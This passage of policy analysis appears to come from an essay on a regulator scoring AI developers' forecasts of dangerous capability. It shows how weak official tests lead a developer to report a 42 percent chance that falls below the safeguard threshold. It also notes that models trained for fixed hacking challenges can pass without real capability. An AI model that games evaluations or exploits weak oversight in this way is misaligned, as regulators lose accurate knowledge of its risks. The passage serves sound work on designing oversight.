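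Disputed outcomes do more damage, because a scored developer has to forecast how officials will rule as well as what will happen. Suppose the developer believes that its model has a 70 percent chance of crossing the tier, but expects officials to miss 40 percent of real crossings because their tests are weak. The chance that they announce a crossing is 0.7 × 0.6, or 42 percent. A proper scoring rule then makes 42 percent the developer's best report, which is below the threshold for safeguards. This happens even if the developer doesn't care about the cost of safeguards, and a higher penalty would only strengthen its incentive to report 42 percent.

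The Office could score narrower forecasts instead, such as the probability that a developer's best model will solve half of a fixed set of hacking challenges by 30 June. Outside testers could settle that question within days, and a few such questions every quarter would build a useful record within two or three years. But developers might train their models for the challenges, and a model can pass a fixed test without being able to carry out a real cyberattack.
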